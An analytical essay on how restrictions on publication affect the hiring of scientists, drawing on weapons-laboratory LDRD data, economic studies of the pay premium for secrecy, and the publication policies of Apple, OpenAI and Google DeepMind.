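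Gusterson argued in a 2003 essay on authorship that weapons designers' reputations spread largely by word of mouth, through design reviews and nuclear tests, rather than through writing. This worked for designers who stayed at the laboratories. Letters and internal notes similarly help members of CERN's big collaborations get jobs, but a CERN referee can describe the work to any employer.

GCHQ delayed public credit for Clifford Cocks and two of his colleagues by more than twenty years. In 1970 James Ellis showed that two people could in principle communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Cocks, who had just arrived from graduate study in mathematics, turned this into a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards. Their colleagues knew what they had done, but GCHQ made little use of the idea and did not let them publish. Whitfield Diffie and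 Martin Hellman published the principle in 1976, and a team at MIT followed with RSA. GCHQ released the story in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. By then a new industry was using the method to protect payments on the internet.

The two groups of academics later won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 2002 and 2015. Cocks became a fellow of the Royal Society in 2015, more than forty years after his discovery. He had stayed at GCHQ and become its chief mathematician, which shows that a very able person could build a career there without public credit, but not that most would. GCHQ now offers some mathematicians a compromise. At the Heilbronn Institute, which it set up with the University of Bristol in 2005, researchers spend half their time on classified problems and half on mathematics they can publish.

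### Fusion research after 1958

Fusion research is a rare case of a whole field moving from secret to open. In the early 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each had a classified programme to get power from fusion, the reaction that drives the sun. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb project, broke this secrecy in April 1956 when he gave a lecture at Harwell on Soviet fusion experiments. The United States and Britain declassified nearly all of their work on magnetic fusion, which holds hot gas in place with magnetic fields, in time for a United Nations conference in Geneva in September 1958.

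The United States declassified its fusion research mainly for reasons other than recruitment. Nobody was close to a working reactor, and the research had little obvious military use. Joan Lisa Bromberg, in her history *Fusion* (1982), also stresses the ambition of Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, to put on an impressive American display at the 1958 Geneva conference. But declassification opened the field to university physicists, most of whom had been kept out because they had no clearance. The American Physical Society soon set up a division for plasma physics, the study of the hot gases involved, and Princeton began to train doctoral students in the subject. An international journal, *Nuclear Fusion*, followed in 1960.

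Declassification does not explain all of this growth, because American spending on physics of every kind rose quickly after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Its benefit to the research is clearer. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported unusually high temperatures in a machine called a tokamak, and many Western physicists doubted them. The following year a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed the result, and laboratories around the world switched to the Soviet design. Such a visit would have been very hard to arrange under the rules of 1955.

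Another branch of fusion research, which compresses tiny pellets of fuel with lasers, stayed largely secret because its physics is close to that of the hydrogen bomb. The US government did not declassify much of it until 1993. Livermore still built a large laser programme before then, which again suggests that secrecy doesn't prevent hiring if the machines are good enough.

### Paying for open research

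The clearest evidence that weapons laboratories use open research to recruit is a programme called Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD). Each laboratory adds a percentage to the cost of the work it does for its sponsors, and its director spends the money on projects that staff propose and reviewers rank. The practice goes back to the Atomic Energy Commission, which let laboratories choose some of their own research partly to "retain the best scientific, technological, and managerial talent", according to the Department of Energy's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026). The department formalised the practice in 1985 and gave it its present name in 1991.

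The department's 17 laboratories spent $1.01 billion on LDRD in the 2025 financial year, or 4.25% of their costs. The three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, accounted for about half of the costs and two-thirds of the LDRD money. The table combines the department's spending figures with counts from Los Alamos's *FY25 Annual Progress Report*, Livermore's *LDRD Program Overview FY25* (2026) and Sandia's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

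| 2025 financial year | Los Alamos | Livermore | Sandia |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDRD spending | $227 million | $177 million | $265 million |
| Share of laboratory costs | 5.54% | 5.92% | 5.48% |
| Postdocs with LDRD work | 439 of 701 (63%) | 205 (55%) | 278 |
| Refereed papers from LDRD | 830 of 2,157 (38%) | 407 of 1,079 (38%) | 416 |
| Postdocs hired to the staff who had LDRD work | 39 of 65 (60%) | 48 (76%) | 19 |

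At Los Alamos and Livermore, the Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) programme receives less than 6% of the money but is connected with 38% of the papers and more than half of the postdocs (recent PhDs on short contracts). These figures come from organisations that want Congress to keep the programme, and their definitions are generous. Both laboratories count a postdoc as an LDRD postdoc if she spends a tenth of her time on LDRD work.

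The hiring figures are also weaker evidence that LDRD helped recruitment than they look. If LDRD helped to turn postdocs into permanent staff, the postdocs it supported should make up a larger share of those hired than of all postdocs. At Livermore they did, by a wide margin, in every year from 2021 to 2025. At Los Alamos their share of those hired was smaller than their share of all postdocs in each of those years. Even Livermore's result has other possible explanations, since managers may give the most attractive projects to the people they already hope to keep. The programme may still help to attract new graduates, but a count of postdocs can't show how many would have come without it.

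One Los Alamos scheme shows how open research can lead a scientist towards secret work. Director's Postdoctoral Fellows get all their funding from Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) in the first year, 66% in the second and 33% in the third, if there is one. The laboratory intends the declining share to push fellows into its regular programmes. Candidates can see from the terms that their initial freedom is temporary.

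In *National Laboratories* (2001), Congress's audit office, GAO, reported that officials believed LDRD attracted scientists who would later do national security work. Universities don't teach weapons science, so the laboratories have to hire people from other fields and train them. At Sandia, 62% of the postdocs hired between 1996 and 1999 had worked on LDRD projects, and Livermore later hired 41% of the postdocs LDRD had funded between 1993 and 1998. But the auditors found the laboratories' reports too inconsistent for Congress to judge the programme's overall value.

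Managers were franker in GAO's *Federal Research* (2004). Managers at the weapons laboratories called LDRD vital for recruitment because their mission "does not readily attract qualified new hires". It also gave new arrivals useful work while they waited for a security clearance. Managers at laboratories that mainly do basic research called it important but less essential, because their ordinary work already attracted scientists. These statements are self-interested, but every laboratory had a reason to defend its budget, so the difference between the two groups is still informative.

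The spending pattern mostly fits the idea that laboratories use LDRD to make up for secrecy. In 2025 Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, put 0.74% of its costs into LDRD, and Berkeley put in 2.43%. But the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, which does open fusion research, put in 5.90%, about as much as Livermore, so a high rate does not by itself show that a laboratory is making up for secrecy.

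Congress created a chance to test the managers' claim when it cut the maximum LDRD charge from 6% to 4% for the 2000 financial year. LDRD spending at the three weapons laboratories fell from $208 million to $132 million. A comparison of job refusals and resignations before and after the cut would be much better evidence than the postdoc shares, but nobody seems to have published one.

LDRD is also an imperfect measure of the freedom to publish. It lets scientists choose their own problems, which many would value even if the results stayed secret. Some of its projects are close to weapons work, including one at Los Alamos that uses AI to design heat-resistant explosives, and 62% of that laboratory's refereed papers come from outside the programme. *NNSA Chief* (Tabirian 2016) reports that Frank Klotz, who then ran the agency in charge of the weapons laboratories, told senators in 2016 that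 the laboratories could compete with private employers through LDRD, staffing incentives and changes in contractor procedures, all of which a recruit gets at once.

Few employees get to do much open research. According to GAO's *Federal Research* (2016), the three laboratories had 28,143 staff in 2015. Only 16.2% charged at least an hour to Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD) that year, and 3.6% charged at least half their time. Only 167 people had charged that much four years in a row. The shares among scientists must be higher, since the total includes staff who do no research, but long careers in LDRD are clearly rare.

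The record suggests that closed laboratories could hire enough scientists to do their work, and that they funded open research partly to attract them. This research took up about 5 or 6% of their budgets, but not all of that spending was a recruiting cost, because the research also produced useful science. The figure does not account for physicists who never applied, whom no laboratory has counted.

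## What price do scientists put on being allowed to publish?

Economists have tried to measure how much extra pay would persuade a scientist to give up publishing, which can't be learned from the weapons laboratories' hiring records. Scott Stern used real job offers to young biologists, and Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach asked PhD candidates about hypothetical jobs. Both methods suggest a typical premium of roughly 15% to 30% of salary. The variation among scientists probably matters more for recruitment, because many would give up publishing for no extra pay and some would refuse at almost any salary.

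### The price and the pay gap

Suppose a candidate, i, holds two job offers that are alike except that one employer lets her publish and the other does not. She takes the closed job only if

pay of closed job ≥ (1 + pᵢ) × pay of open job

where pᵢ is her price of publishing. If the open job pays $100,000 and her price is 0.2, the closed job has to pay at least $120,000. The price is zero for someone who doesn't care either way and negative for someone who finds writing papers a burden. For someone who would refuse the closed job at any salary, it is in effect infinite. Pay here means everything with a money value, including bonuses and shares.

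Sauermann and Roach distinguish the premium that a particular scientist requires from the pay gap that appears in the market. Economists call that gap a compensating differential, meaning the extra pay that comes with a job because it lacks an attractive feature. Suppose that nine of ten scientists would need premiums of 0, 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 and 80% to take a closed job, and the tenth would never take one. If closed employers have two posts to fill and can find the two scientists who need no premium, they don't have to offer one. To fill four posts they must offer 10% more, and to fill eight they must offer 40% more. The gap therefore depends on how many closed jobs there are as well as on what scientists want. If closed employers pay everyone the same, most of the people who accept get more than they would have settled for.

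A firm's gains from openness also affect the pay gap. In Stern's model, an open job pays less than a closed one by γ(α − φβ), where α is the scientist's taste for open science, β is the firm's extra profit from her contact with outside researchers, φ is the share of that profit she can bargain for, and γ is her ability. If firms gained a lot from openness and scientists won a large share of the gain, open jobs could pay more than closed ones even if every scientist liked publishing. A pay gap in favour of closed jobs may therefore understate how much scientists value publication.

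### Several offers to the same biologist

Between June 1998 and June 1999, Stern surveyed biologists with PhDs who were looking for permanent research posts. He found them through four American research institutions, two job fairs and a website where they had posted their CVs. They described every offer they had received, including the salary, any bonus or stock options, and whether the employer would let them publish in refereed journals. The survey covered 107 people with 223 offers. Stern excluded non-research jobs, such as management consulting, and people with only one offer, because he was comparing offers made to the same person. That left 66 people with 166 offers from companies, medical centres, universities and government laboratories. The average starting salary was about $62,000.

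Stern needed to compare several offers made to the same person because better scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Suppose a strong scientist has one closed offer at $100,000 and three open ones at $80,000, while a weaker scientist has three closed offers at $50,000 and one open one at $40,000. Each would earn a fifth less in an open job. Yet across all eight offers, the open jobs pay $70,000 on average and the closed ones $62,500, so anyone who compared only the averages would conclude that openness comes with higher pay.

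Stern avoided this mistake by giving each person her own baseline salary in the calculation, which economists call a fixed effect. The baseline accounts for everything that is the same across her offers, such as talent, training and reputation, leaving the difference between her open and closed offers. Baselines differed greatly between people, with scientists a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ranking nearly 40% below and above the median, respectively.

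The table gives Stern's results for permission to publish. He used the logarithm of salary, and the table converts his estimates into the percentages by which closed jobs paid more and open jobs paid less.

| Comparison | Open job pays | Closed job pays |
|---|---|---|
| Across all offers, ignoring who received them | 3% more | 3% less |
| Between offers to the same person | 24% less | 31% more |
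| Same person, allowing for promotion prospects, bonus and stock options | 21% less | 27% more |
| Same person, allowing also for type of employer | 16% less | 20% more |
| Same person, without university and postdoctoral jobs | 13% less | 15% more |

Stern describes his main result as both a 25% discount for open jobs and a 25% premium for closed ones. These differ, because a job that pays 25% less would need a 33% raise to match the other. The formula for pᵢ uses the premium, so the figure to compare with it is about 31%, or 15% if academic jobs are excluded. The 15% figure is probably the better guide to a choice between two non-academic laboratories, since university and industrial jobs differ in many ways besides publication.

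Both figures are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to about 63% for the 31% premium, and from slightly below zero to about 35% for the 15% premium. The main cause is that few of the jobs barred publication. Of the 116 offers for which Stern had an answer, 91% allowed it, which leaves about ten that did not. Only people who received both kinds of offer help to estimate the difference in pay, and there were at most about ten of them. A few firms that barred publication but paid unusually well for unrelated reasons could have produced much of the estimated premium.

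The same survey has stronger evidence. Stern also asked how strongly each employer encouraged publication, on a scale from 1 to 5, and these answers varied much more. Each extra point went with about 7% less pay, or about 5% with academic jobs excluded. He estimates that the difference between the bottom and top of the scale is worth about 20% of salary outside universities. The respondents' rankings of their offers show a similar pattern. Of the 53 people who ranked them, only 16 put their best-paid offer first for freedom to choose projects.

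### Is it publication or independence?

Jobs that allow publication often come with other freedoms. Stern found that offers also paid less when the employer would let the biologist continue her current research. When he considered the measures together, the pay reduction associated with permission to publish fell to about 6% and became too uncertain to distinguish from zero, while the reduction associated with continuing one's own research stayed at about 16%. With so few closed offers, he could not separate permission to publish from encouragement to do so. The 25% therefore looks more like the pay biologists give up to work as academics do, with publication as one part of it.

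Some economists have read the result mainly as evidence about independence. *Scientific workforce* (Williams 2015), a lecture for graduate students at MIT, describes a model by Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein that starts from Stern's gap. A company can order a scientist to work on the most profitable approach, whereas a university leaves the choice to her. The company must therefore pay her a premium for the chance that it will overrule her, and this premium does not depend on whether she can publish. If she would want an extra $40,000 a year to work on an approach she disliked, and expected that to happen a quarter of the time, her premium would be $10,000.

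If scientists mostly want to choose their own problems, a closed laboratory can give them much of what they want without releasing anything. The American weapons laboratories did this by setting aside money for projects that staff proposed. If scientists want readers and credit, the freedom to choose problems will make up for less of what they lose. Stern's data can't show which motive matters more, and the two may be hard to separate even in principle, because a scientist who chooses her own problem often does so with an audience in mind.

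The comparison also assumes that all the offers were serious and that open employers were no better at judging candidates than closed ones. If open employers were better, they might make fewer but more generous offers, which would hide some of the gap. Stern tried to record offers just before people accepted one, when the terms were final. Williams reports that in the published version of the study the accepted offers resembled the rejected ones, and people with one offer resembled people with several. Both checks help, but they don't increase the number of closed jobs in the sample.

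The published version appeared in *Management Science* in 2004. In its abstract, Stern still concluded that scientists accept lower pay for open science, but described only "a negative relationship between wages and science" and dropped the 25% figure given in the 1999 working paper.

### Asking scientists directly

Stern's model assumes that scientists differ in ability but have the same taste for open science. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, tested this assumption on more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about to look for work. The candidates compared hypothetical industry jobs, some of which allowed publication while others paid more but did not. Some candidates were unwilling to give up publishing at virtually any price, but more than a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would have given it up for free.

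The best-known summary of these results, Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015), reports that the median scientist would need 18% more salary to accept a job that didn't let them publish, and that 24% would need nothing extra. Sauermann and Roach's own abstract contains neither number, so both are second-hand. They fit the abstract, since one would expect the share needing nothing extra to be higher among people who already planned to work in industry. The median is the right figure to quote, because an average would depend almost entirely on the number assigned to people who would refuse any offer.

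The survey improves greatly on Stern's study by measuring the whole spread of prices. Real offers show only the pay that employers chose to offer, but a hypothetical question can show what a scientist would have wanted from an employer who never approached her. A survey can also make the imaginary jobs identical except for publishing, which removes the doubt about whether Stern's closed firms differed in other ways.

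Hypothetical answers can mislead because nobody has to live with them. A student who says she would never give up publishing might change her mind when she has a salary offer and a mortgage, and one who says papers mean nothing to her might miss them after three years in a closed laboratory. Preferences also shift before scientists reach the job market. Roach and Sauermann followed 854 PhD students at 39 American universities, and BioTechniques' *The Real Reasons PhDs Are Leaving Academia* reports that 80% were interested in an academic research career in 2010 but only 55% in 2013. Interest in an academic career is not the same as wanting to publish, but the price a student gives in the first year of her doctorate may be a poor guide to the one she would give in her last.

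The two studies seem to conflict in one respect. If about a quarter of scientists would give up publishing for no extra pay, and only 9% of jobs forbid it, closed employers should be able to fill their posts without a premium, but Stern found one. Employers may set salaries with a more typical candidate in mind because they can't see how much each candidate would accept. Stern's biologists may also have cared more about publishing than most scientists, since many had already spent years as postdocs, often at leading institutions. Or the ten closed offers may have been misleading. The similarity between Sauermann and Roach's median of 18% and Stern's 15% for non-academic jobs is encouraging, but Stern's estimate is so imprecise that it would also have been compatible with 5% or 30%.

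The difference in method matters to employers. Stern's result implies that a firm can save on salaries by letting people publish. But in an earlier working paper based on their survey of 1,400 life scientists, *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2011) found that those who wanted industrial careers valued publishing particularly little. Many of them would not accept a pay cut to be allowed to publish. A company that wanted its staff to write papers to keep up with outside research might have to pay them extra.

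### Abler scientists ask for more

In both samples, Sauermann and Roach found that scientists who thought themselves more able put a higher price on publishing, as did those from top-tier institutions. One reason is that most of the credit in science goes to a small number of people, so someone who expects to be among them gives up more by not publishing. Stern's model also assumes that the value of open science rises with ability.

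Abler scientists also expect higher pay, whether or not they can publish. Suppose a typical candidate would accept an open job at $100,000 or a closed one at $110,000, while a strong candidate would accept an open job at $130,000 or a closed one at $160,000. A closed laboratory that offers everyone $140,000 will attract the typical candidate but lose the strong one to any open competitor that pays $130,000. Because its posts are filled, its managers might conclude that secrecy had not hurt recruitment.

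In their extended abstract, Sauermann and Roach conclude from this that firms are unlikely to recruit top scientists without offering publishing opportunities. But the evidence they describe is that scientists want a higher salary if they can't publish, and a rich enough employer can pay it. Some people would refuse at almost any salary. If they are concentrated among the best scientists, as the link with ability suggests, money will not fully solve the problem.

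Ability here is self-rated, and confident people may both overrate themselves and expect too much from publishing. Training at a leading university is a more objective sign, but professors there may teach their students to value papers, which would make those students willing to give up more pay to publish even if they were no more talented. Stern has a little evidence that does not depend on self-assessment. Scientists who received the best pay offers, after adjusting for the features of each job, were somewhat more likely to accept a post that let them publish. The correlation was 0.24, and he calls the calculation preliminary.

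A more basic objection is that the scientists who care most about publishing may not be the ones a closed laboratory most needs. Justine Boudou linked the wages and publications of 40 cohorts of American PhDs to estimate how productive each person would be in a university and in industry. The correlation between the two was only 0.28. People with higher industrial productivity needed smaller premiums to work in industry. Where the two abilities differed most, firms were more likely to hire people with excellent academic records and later lay them off.

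Boudou compares industry with universities, so the result reflects industrial work as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of publication rules. It still weakens the argument that an employer loses a lot when it fails to recruit someone with a strong publication record. If the most academic candidates go elsewhere, a laboratory that wants to make a known process cheaper may lose little, but one that needs new ideas it can't specify in advance probably loses more.

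### Why the reason for publishing changes the price

Sauermann and Roach also found that, other things being equal, scientists who valued papers mainly for their use in the job market needed a smaller premium than those who wanted to advance knowledge. This suggests that money replaces the career value of a publication record more easily than it replaces the benefit to other people.

In the larger survey, candidates put a higher price on being allowed to publish if they cared about recognition from peers or contributing to society, and a lower price if they cared more about money. A closed employer that raises its salaries therefore attracts mostly people who already care about pay. This might do little harm to the work at a paint company, but a good deal at a laboratory whose staff are supposed to warn the public about dangers.

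Scientists who publish to advance their careers may later ask for more money or leave. If they make up much of the staff, the saving that Stern measured at hiring may shrink over a few years. His survey recorded only starting salaries, so it could not show this.

### What carries over to AI researchers

These figures cover biologists, and scientists and engineers as a whole, so applying them to AI researchers requires some assumptions. People in AI have long believed that publishing matters a great deal to researchers there. In 2015, BGR's *How Apple's Obsession With Secrecy Hurts Its Software* quoted the Montreal researcher Yoshua Bengio: "The really strong people don't want to go into a closed environment." Trevor Darrell, who managed a machine-learning centre at Berkeley, called the ability to keep publishing the most important factor for top students choosing a career.

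Both men knew the students, and their opinion agrees with the finding that ability and elite training raise the price scientists put on publishing. But they were professors who valued open research and competed with companies for talent, and they did not say how much extra pay would have changed a student's mind. Their claim is about the best students, so it could be true even if a large group of AI researchers would not mind secrecy at all.

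The wide spread of prices is the finding most likely to hold in AI, since there is no obvious reason why AI researchers' tastes should vary less than those of biologists or engineers. The link between ability and price probably holds too, as long as they still earn their reputations through public work. If employers instead judged candidates by private tests or by the products they had worked on, good researchers would lose less by not publishing, and their price might fall.

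The percentages are much harder to apply to higher salaries. An 18% premium on the average salary in Stern's survey comes to about $11,000 a year. On a salary of $500,000 it would be $90,000, and nobody knows whether researchers at that level would want so much. If they value publishing at a fixed sum, the percentage falls as salaries rise. But it could also rise, because people who already have plenty of money may prefer more freedom to more pay. High salaries may also have attracted people who care more about pay, and Sauermann and Roach's results suggest that such people ask for less to give up publishing.

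The number of closed jobs has also changed. About one offer in eleven in Stern's survey forbade publication, whereas frontier labs now hold back much of their research. In the example of the ten scientists, closed employers could fill two posts with people who didn't mind the restriction, but to fill eight they had to attract someone who wanted 40% more pay. If AI researchers' preferences vary in a similar way, the market premium for secrecy should have risen as more labs restricted publication, even if no researcher's preferences changed. But restrictions at several employers would also leave researchers fewer open jobs to turn to, which could push the premium back down.

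Many AI employers also fall between the two kinds of job in these studies, because they approve some papers and block others. Sauermann and Roach compared jobs that allowed publishing with jobs that did not, and Stern's main question had a yes or no answer. Stern's scale of encouragement suggests that the degree of freedom to publish matters, since pay fell steadily as employers encouraged publication more. But neither he nor Sauermann and Roach estimated how much extra pay scientists would want for accepting a six-month embargo or a veto that managers rarely use. Both would probably require less than a complete ban, though a candidate who does not know how often managers use the veto may assume the worst.

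The formula assumes two jobs that differ only in their publication rules, but few AI researchers get to choose between such jobs. The open alternative to a frontier lab is often a university with far less computing power. A researcher who leaves the university for the lab may do so for the machines, the colleagues or the salary, just as physicists went to CERN for its accelerators. She may still value publishing highly, but that can't be inferred from her move. Moves between AI companies make a closer comparison because the equipment and pay are more alike.

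## What do the moves of AI researchers show about publication?

Managers in the AI industry have believed that publication rules affect where researchers choose to work. Apple dropped a ban on publishing in 2016 to attract staff, and a founder of OpenAI privately described openness as a recruiting strategy. Google DeepMind has recently lost researchers while restricting publication, but higher pay elsewhere and a turn towards products probably explain much of the loss. Publishing can also make it harder for employers to keep staff, because competitors can use papers to identify researchers to hire.

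### Apple's ban and its reversal

Until late 2016 Apple did not let its AI researchers publish. It wanted to keep secret anything it might add to a future product, according to Reisinger (2016), in *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper*. Its researchers attended conferences, but they gave no papers and named their employer only if asked. 9to5Mac's *Apple’s artificial intelligence work is being hurt by its extreme secrecy* (2015), which summarises a Bloomberg report, adds a complaint from Graham Taylor, a machine-learning professor at the University of Guelph, that new recruits could not update their LinkedIn pages.

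Some evidence suggests money did not make up for this. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, a founder of OpenAI, wrote to Elon Musk, one of its main backers, that Apple was "a bit desperate" and was offering people $550,000 in cash, presumably plus shares. He did not think "anyone good" was accepting. OpenAI was offering a salary of $175,000 and a target bonus of $125,000, so Apple's cash offer was about 80% higher. But Brockman was competing with Apple for the same people and had probably heard about its offers second-hand. Apple also had a much less prominent research group than Google or Facebook, as MIT Technology Review's *Apple Gets Its First Director of AI* (2016) points out, and candidates may have turned it down for that reason.

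The new director was Ruslan Salakhutdinov, a deep learning specialist from Carnegie Mellon University. In December 2016, two months after his arrival, he told a large AI conference in Barcelona that Apple would start to publish. One of his slides read "Can we publish? Yes.", according to Slashdot's *Apple To Start Publishing AI Research To Hasten Deep Learning* (2016). SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) reports that he said the aim was to attract and keep good researchers. Engadget's *Apple will publish its AI research* calls recruitment only the most likely motive, pending more detail from Apple. Apple must have decided before the speech, because its researchers had submitted their first paper, on training image recognition with synthetic pictures, in mid-November.

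Apple's researchers still did not have full freedom to publish after the reversal. Reisinger notes that the company didn't explain how it chose which findings to release, so it presumably kept a veto. In July 2017 it opened a website about its engineers' machine-learning projects (Vanian, 2017, *Apple Just Got More Public About Its Artificial Intelligence Plans*). Many of the early articles there named a team, such as the Siri team, instead of individual authors. The articles were useful to readers but, like the papers Gosset published under a pseudonym, did little for their writers' careers.

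It is unclear how much the change helped, because Apple has not released figures on how many candidates refused its offers before and after 2016. Apple hired Ian Goodfellow, a well-known researcher, from Google in 2019, but one hire proves very little, and he left in 2022 over its rules on working from the office. The decision itself is better evidence. Apple's managers knew why candidates were turning them down, and they concluded that the ban did more harm than good, even though Apple is one of the most secretive companies in the industry.

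### Sutskever's email

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that promised to share its work. A few weeks later Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, emailed Elon Musk to argue that releasing AI openly might make the world less safe. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied on 2 January 2016 that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. But he thought that sharing everything was "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes", and Musk agreed.

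Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the documents in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2024) had quoted it in a blog post about the dispute to show that Musk had never expected full openness, but the quotation in the main text stops just before the remark about recruitment. Journalists found the rest in the emails published with the post, and VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* quotes the whole sentence.

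Sutskever's remark is unusually direct evidence of what an employer thought, because he was writing privately and had no reason to flatter researchers. It also shows that he expected the benefit of openness to be temporary. OpenAI did not hide this completely. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a *Wired* fact checker saying that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be later. Still, a candidate who chose OpenAI for its openness was relying on a policy that its founders already expected to change.

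The emails do not show how much of OpenAI's early success in hiring came from openness. OpenAI admitted in a draft of its launch announcement that its pay was low compared with what others would offer. It gave its founding team $275,000 and some shares in Y Combinator, a start-up investor, while Facebook had verbally offered one founding researcher about $1.25 million a year. The team evidently accepted much less than they could have earned, but they were also joining a non-profit with an ambitious goal and excellent colleagues. The founders did not trust those attractions to be enough, and when Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers, he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

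OpenAI became less open, as Sutskever had predicted. When it released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training method from its report. The company still grew very quickly afterwards. Openness may matter most to a new laboratory, which can't yet offer the best computers, a famous product or valuable shares.

### DeepMind's embargo

Hassabis's own laboratory, DeepMind, had attracted academics partly by publishing its major results. The company, which Google bought in 2014, described in scientific journals how its program AlphaGo beat human champions at Go and how AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former research scientists, reported that DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation,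 warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

DeepMind's main change was a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Researchers also often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a researcher who could not imagine the company releasing its transformer papers today. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017. DeepMind also blocked some papers altogether, including comparisons that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors', according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

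Six months is long enough for another team to publish the same idea, but many researchers would probably mind the veto more, because it can block a paper permanently.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to research and that the new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. One former researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish was a "career killer", and the newspaper reported that the reviews had contributed to some departures. Neither the newspaper nor DeepMind said how many.

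*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports August 2026 figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff. The figures are based on public information about 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of all hires in these fields across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but three years later it made only 18.6% of them. Worldwide, about twelve people joined DeepMind for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, compared with about two in the third quarter of 2026. The table compares DeepMind with three competitors.

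| Company | Arrivals per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 | Share of people who left DeepMind in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | – |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – | 21% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 14% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 25% |

Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and his researchers think the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions. The figures support only the claim about timing.

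### Did the decline follow the rules?

Zeki's published figures give only the beginning and end of the decline, so DeepMind's position could have worsened steadily from 2023 or dropped suddenly in 2025. The date of the rules is also uncertain, because the Financial Times was describing a policy already in force. Google had begun to hold work back earlier. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told staff that February that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products.

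Competition for DeepMind's staff began before April 2025. A former DeepMind researcher co-founded the French company Mistral in 2023, which is one of the two companies that have gained most from DeepMind's falling share in Europe. OpenAI opened a London office the same year. In December 2024 it announced an office in Zurich and hired three DeepMind researchers to start it. These cases don't show when the decline began, but they make it unlikely that all of it came after the embargo.

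DeepMind's own hiring also shrank less than its falling share suggests. Zeki found that hiring across the sector had grown by 23% a year since 2022. If hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa grew at the same rate, the total there would have risen by 86% in three years. DeepMind's 18.6% of the later total would then be about 30% fewer people than its 49% of the earlier one. Its share fell by more than 60%, but much of that fall came from hiring by newer laboratories that had barely begun to recruit in Europe in 2022.

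The ratio of arrivals to departures is just as easy to misread, because it depends on growth. If 8% of a laboratory's researchers leave every year and its staff grows by 88% a year, it must hire 96 people for every 100 on its staff, or twelve for each departure. If growth slows to 8%, it hires only 16, and the ratio drops to two even though researchers are no more likely to leave. The same arithmetic suggests that about 7% of Anthropic's technical staff and about 20% of OpenAI's left in a year. These are rough estimates, since the growth rates are averages from 2022 and the ratios are for 2025. DeepMind's starting quarter was also unusual, because Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, in April 2023. Any Brain staff whom Zeki counted as arrivals would have raised DeepMind's ratio.

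DeepMind lost many important people. Nolan's list includes John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold and left for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, a leader of Gemini, who left for OpenAI. But Zeki's two headline numbers would have fallen as competitors grew even if DeepMind had kept its publication rules.

### What else drove people out

Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that the departures were due to cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration at Google's place in the AI race, poor morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Publication is not among the causes she lists from them, though it came up in her conversation with Hurd. Five anonymous people are a small sample, and engineers may care less about papers than research scientists do. Still, the embargo would probably be on the list if it had been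 a leading cause.

Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) adds more causes. Google missed several release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro, and one engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time. Some staff objected to an April 2026 contract that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Another engineer said Google had given some staff large bonuses to stay, which suggests its managers thought money was at least part of the problem.

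The turn to products may be the hardest cause of departures to separate from limits on publication. One former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research laboratory before 2023 were suddenly asked to build products. In one example, DeepMind moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other work during the year before July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, which reports that nearly a quarter of the full-time authors had left. Zeki found a larger loss, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors, but it counted a different group. These scientists had worked on protein structure, whereas the reported embargo covered generative AI, so the loss of their old project is a likelier reason for leaving than the embargo.

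Jeff Dean's departure in August 2026 fits the same explanation. He left with three senior colleagues to start a company and said independence would give him more room to pursue scientific discovery, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Stern's biologists also seemed to care at least as much about continuing their own research as about permission to publish. A laboratory that turns to products usually restricts both, and researchers who leave may not know which restriction they minded more.

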